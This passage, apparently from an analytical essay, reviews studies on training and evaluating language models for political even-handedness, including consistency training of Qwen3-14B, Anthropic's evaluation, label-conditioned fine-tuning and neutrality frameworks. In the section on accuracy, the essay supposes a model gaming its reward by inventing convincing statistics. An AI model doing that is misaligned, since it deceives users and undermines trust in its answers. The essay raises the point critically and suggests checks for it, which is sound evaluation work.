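| Qwen3-14B, after | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |

These gains are far too large to be due to chance in the test, and they also appear with other judges. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as judges, the trained model scored 45% to 60% for sentiment, up from 17% to 23% before training, and it ranked first on both scores with each judge.

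But 61.5% is still far from equal treatment. If the percentage is a simple rescaling of the 0-to-2 scale, the average pair went from 1.58 to 0.77, where 1 means a slight difference. A model would get the same score if it treated 23% of the pairs equally and showed a slight bias in the rest.

The comparison with commercial models also gives the trained model an advantage. Its training judge used the same list of 38 techniques as the test's sentiment judge, and "Tell me how good … is" appears in both the training prompts and the test. The researchers don't mention removing the test's subjects from the training set. Familiar subjects might explain more of the gain than familiar wording, which can't explain all of it because the sentiment score also rose by 40 points on "Argue that" requests and by 34 on requests for evidence.

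Training also changed Qwen's results on a very different test. Using a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), the researchers asked Qwen to choose between outcomes for different groups of people, then calculated how many lives in one group its choices treated as equal to one life in another. Before training, its choices implied that a white person's life was worth about 38 times as much as a life in four other racial groups, on (geometric) average. Training cut this ratio to about 3.3. The gaps between political and religious groups also narrowed.

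The published tables contain no scores for a model trained on only one half of the prompts, so it isn't clear from them whether both halves are necessary. There is also no control trained on non-political prompts with the same helpfulness judge. Such a control would show how much of the improvement comes from Qwen becoming more willing to answer.

### How Anthropic's test decides

Anthropic's test is the best evidence that the training generalises, because other researchers wrote it and its templates differ from those used in training. According to its documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the judge compares the answers to two opposing requests and decides whether A is better, B is better, or both are similarly helpful. In Anthropic's own runs, a pair passes if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. The final score is the share of pairs that pass.

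The judge rates the helpfulness of arguments by their evidence and persuasiveness, of stories and jokes by their originality and craft, and of explanations by their thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. It scores refusals and acknowledgement of opposing views separately, so adding a caveat to both answers doesn't by itself lower a model's even-handedness score.

A pair of equally poor answers also passes, which helps explain how the untrained Qwen passed 82% of the pairs when its average helpfulness on the other test was only 52%. After training, its refusal rate fell from 4% to zero, and the share of answers that mentioned opposing views rose slightly, from 39% to 43%. So the improvement didn't come from refusing both sides or dropping counterarguments.

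As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Most pairs pass, so two judges who each passed 90% at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55, a moderate level. Anthropic found the largest disagreement on Llama 4, whose answers GPT-5 rated more leniently. A score of 98% leaves little room for improvement on this test, but a stricter judge might still find differences.

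Anthropic also acknowledges that the choice of criteria is partly arbitrary. A judge that checked only length would miss loaded language, and one that required "although" in the same place in both answers would fail almost every model. The test covers only single replies about American politics and gives every topic equal weight.

### A system prompt instead of training

A developer can also ask a model to be even-handed. Anthropic adds such instructions to conversations on its website, but not to requests from programmers who use the model directly. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 both ways:

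| | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instructions | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| With the instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The instructions made the rhetoric more equal but made the answers less helpful by almost the same amount. Telling GPT-3.5 to be unbiased when labelling news had a similar weakness, because it reduced the measured bias partly by making the model commit itself less often.

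Part of this loss reflects a disagreement about what a good answer is. Anthropic instructs the model to end a persuasive text with opposing perspectives or disputed facts. The helpfulness judge accepts a brief caveat but marks down longer counterarguments, so a model that follows the instructions thoroughly will lose points. An evaluator who wanted users to hear both sides could count the same answers as an improvement.

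The researchers conclude that prompting alone doesn't remove this kind of bias. Their prompt didn't, but it was the only one they tried, and they tested it on a different model from the one they trained. Giving Qwen a prompt based on the two scoring rubrics would be a fairer comparison.

### Where the midpoint comes from

The two anchors determine the midpoint that is treated as balanced. If the left anchor is strongly slanted and the right one only mildly, the midpoint is left of centre. On a scale where zero is balanced, anchors at −8 and +4 have a midpoint of −2, so training would reward answers that lean left by that amount.

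Phan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and audited the anchors. A judge model found 97.6% of Gemini's left-right pairs different enough to use. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 scored slightly higher, but GPT-5.5 scored only 44.6% because its left and right versions were often nearly the same. The audit checks whether the two anchors differ and whether each leans in the intended direction, but not whether they lean equally far, and no human has rated them.

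The final test compares answers about opposing subjects and doesn't use the anchors, so a badly skewed midpoint should have shown up there as unequal treatment. The large improvement on that test suggests that any skew is modest, unless the judges share it. Human raters from both parties could check this cheaply by placing a sample of the anchors on a common scale.

The choice of pairs is open to a similar objection. Empathy and logic are not really opposites, and an honest writer might not describe the streamer Hasan Piker and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes in matching terms. When the facts about two subjects differ, identical rhetoric can distort them. The researchers' own list of manipulative techniques includes "false balance", which means giving equal weight to unequal arguments.

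All the pairs come from American and Western politics, and the training data leaves out regional conflicts that don't fit the American left and right. The researchers expect the method to work in multi-party systems, but haven't tried it. In a country with six main parties, someone would first have to decide which parties or policies to treat as counterparts.

### Helpful answers may still be wrong

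The paper and its appendices include no tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge, reasoning or media bias detection. The claim that training preserves the model's helpfulness is based on political requests, so it is unclear whether or how training affected Qwen's ability to judge if an article is slanted.

This training could make answers less accurate. An answer needs specific evidence, such as dates, statistics or court cases, to get a good helpfulness score, but the judge's instructions don't include checking whether the evidence is true. A small model could get a higher reward by inventing convincing statistics, and could do so equally for both sides. Checking a few hundred factual claims from answers written before and after training would show whether this happened.

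The researchers could also easily add a media bias test by giving both versions of Qwen the same labelled articles and comparing their accuracy on left-leaning and right-leaning ones. Consistency training might help, because a model that has learned to avoid loaded words may also recognise them more easily. But the training rewards only even-handed writing, which is a different skill from reading accurately.

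### Labelling slanted answers by their slant

A developer may have only slanted example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested whether honest labels can limit how slanted the model becomes. Each training prompt includes a label describing the political perspective from which someone will judge the answer. When the model is in use, the prompt instead includes a label that never appeared in training, "UNBIASED", with a short definition. The method is meant to teach the model how answers depend on the label, so that it can follow a new one.

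Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training answers under four labels: strong progressive, moderate progressive, moderate conservative and strong conservative. Under a progressive label, progressive requests got strong answers and conservative requests got weak ones. Conservative labels reversed this. Harris and colleagues used 6,300 of these answers to train three versions of Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, one with the correct labels, one with the same labels shuffled, and one with no labels. The shuffled version shows whether adding a label to the prompt has an effect on its own. They trained each version five times with different random seeds.

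They then ran Anthropic's test, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The hedging gap is the difference in hedging between the two answers in a pair, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version | Even-handed pairs | Refusals | Hedging gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, told to be unbiased | 82.0% | 8.7% | not given |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% | 1.31 |
| No labels | 49.8% | 3.8% | 1.67 |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% | 1.69 |

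Correct labels clearly helped, and the shuffled control shows that they helped because they matched the answers. But they only limited the harm from bad data, and all three fine-tuned versions were less even-handed than the original Llama. Training without labels lowered even-handedness by 32 percentage points, and correct labels prevented a little under half of that loss.

The training may have made the models inconsistent rather than politically slanted. If the four labels were about equally common, the data favoured neither side overall. A model without useful labels would learn that answers are sometimes strong and sometimes weak, with no way to tell which to write. If it picked at random, the two answers in a pair would match about half the time, which is close to the scores of 49.8% and 49.4%. That could be a coincidence, but the results don't show which side the models favoured. Training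 on answers that all lean the same way would be a harder test and closer to a developer's real problem.

A developer who can label every example by its slant could also use those labels to discard or rewrite the worst ones. Harris and colleagues don't compare their method with either option. Their method would be most useful when the slanted data also teaches the model something valuable that the developer can't get elsewhere. They treat the results as only directional, partly because the judge model and the model that wrote the training answers come from the same family. They did not test these models on a media bias task.

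### What neutral should mean

Phan and colleagues separate bias from opinion. In their example, someone who hates cats isn't biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. By this standard, a model can prefer one party's policies without being biased, as long as it holds both parties to the same rules.

In practice, their training also changed the model's opinions. They had Qwen choose between pairs of policies from a list of 136 and placed the result on a scale where Kamala Harris scores −9.6 and Donald Trump +9.7. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the middle but still on the Democratic side. The scale is rough because the politicians' positions come from a language model's simulations of them.

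The researchers point out that the midpoint on an issue may differ from what people would agree on, and they don't claim that it is the right position. Suppose one party wants a minimum wage of $7 and the other $15, and most citizens would settle on $13 after hearing the arguments. A model trained towards the midpoint would favour $11 instead. Its answer would also shift whenever either party moved to a more extreme position.

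Mazeika and colleagues suggest instead using a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who study an issue and recommend a policy. They simulated one by having language models play citizens with profiles drawn from American census data, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to match the assembly's choices. On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its measured political bias fell visibly.

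This shows that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model a set of collective preferences, but not that real citizens hold those preferences. A language model that leans left may also lean left when it plays a retired farmer from Kansas. Comparing the simulated assembly's recommendations with those of a real one would test this. Even a perfect simulation would represent only one country, and majorities can be unfair to minorities.

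Other researchers doubt that any target is truly neutral. Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that every answer to a political question takes some kind of position, and that staying silent can also favour one side, usually the status quo. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. For example, a model can refuse to answer, avoid taking a side, present several reasonable views or be open about its bias, and society can rely on a variety of models with different leanings. Their tests on nine models, reported in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), found that each approach has a drawback. Refusals were safe but not useful, while presenting several views was fair but risked overwhelming the reader. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same framework, calls for research into which approaches users value.

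*Embracing Contradiction* explains part of the problem using the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Roughly, these mean applying the same rules to every side, not intending to favour any side, and not giving any side an advantage in the end. Rawls argued that the three can't all be achieved together, and he considered neutrality of effect impossible. Consistency training is closest to neutrality of procedure. Two equally well-written essays on immigration may still change more minds in one direction, and no test of equal treatment would detect that.

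A 2026 dispute shows how much a model's measured bias depends on the test's instructions and questions. The *Washington Post* reported that GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument in 80% of its answers to political questions. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic reran the test and got a similar result with the newspaper's instructions, which limited answers to 30 words. The figure fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the instructions. It fell to 16% when the critic also removed questions on which one party's supposed position had little support among its voters, such as whether America should conquer new territory for resources.

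The critic's objection to the word limit is reasonable, since few people ask for a 30-word answer to a political question. The last step is more debatable. It kept only questions on which at least 30% of each party's supporters held the view assigned to their side, which makes neutrality depend on current party opinion. The critic also complains that this opinion shifts. For example, scepticism about tariffs was once a common Republican view, but a model that still expresses it now looks left-wing. A fixed standard would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose it.

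A model can also present both sides and still favour one. On the remaining questions, the critic's judge models still rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers as at least slightly left of centre overall, compared with about 16% for Claude Opus 4.8. One reader of the post asks whether even a perfect score in the middle would be neutral or just a bias towards centrism.

Equal treatment, however it is defined, is harder to apply to questions of fact. On climate change or vaccines, an accurate summary of the evidence may sound partisan in the United States, and training reward models on true statements usually made them favour left-leaning statements. Anthropic wants Claude to stay factually accurate on every topic, to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to describe each side's views in terms that side would accept. Phan and colleagues similarly write that their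 method affects only contested framing and leaves consensus positions alone. But their reward doesn't identify which positions have consensus support, and they didn't test whether the trained model still states a consensus position plainly when the two anchors frame it differently.
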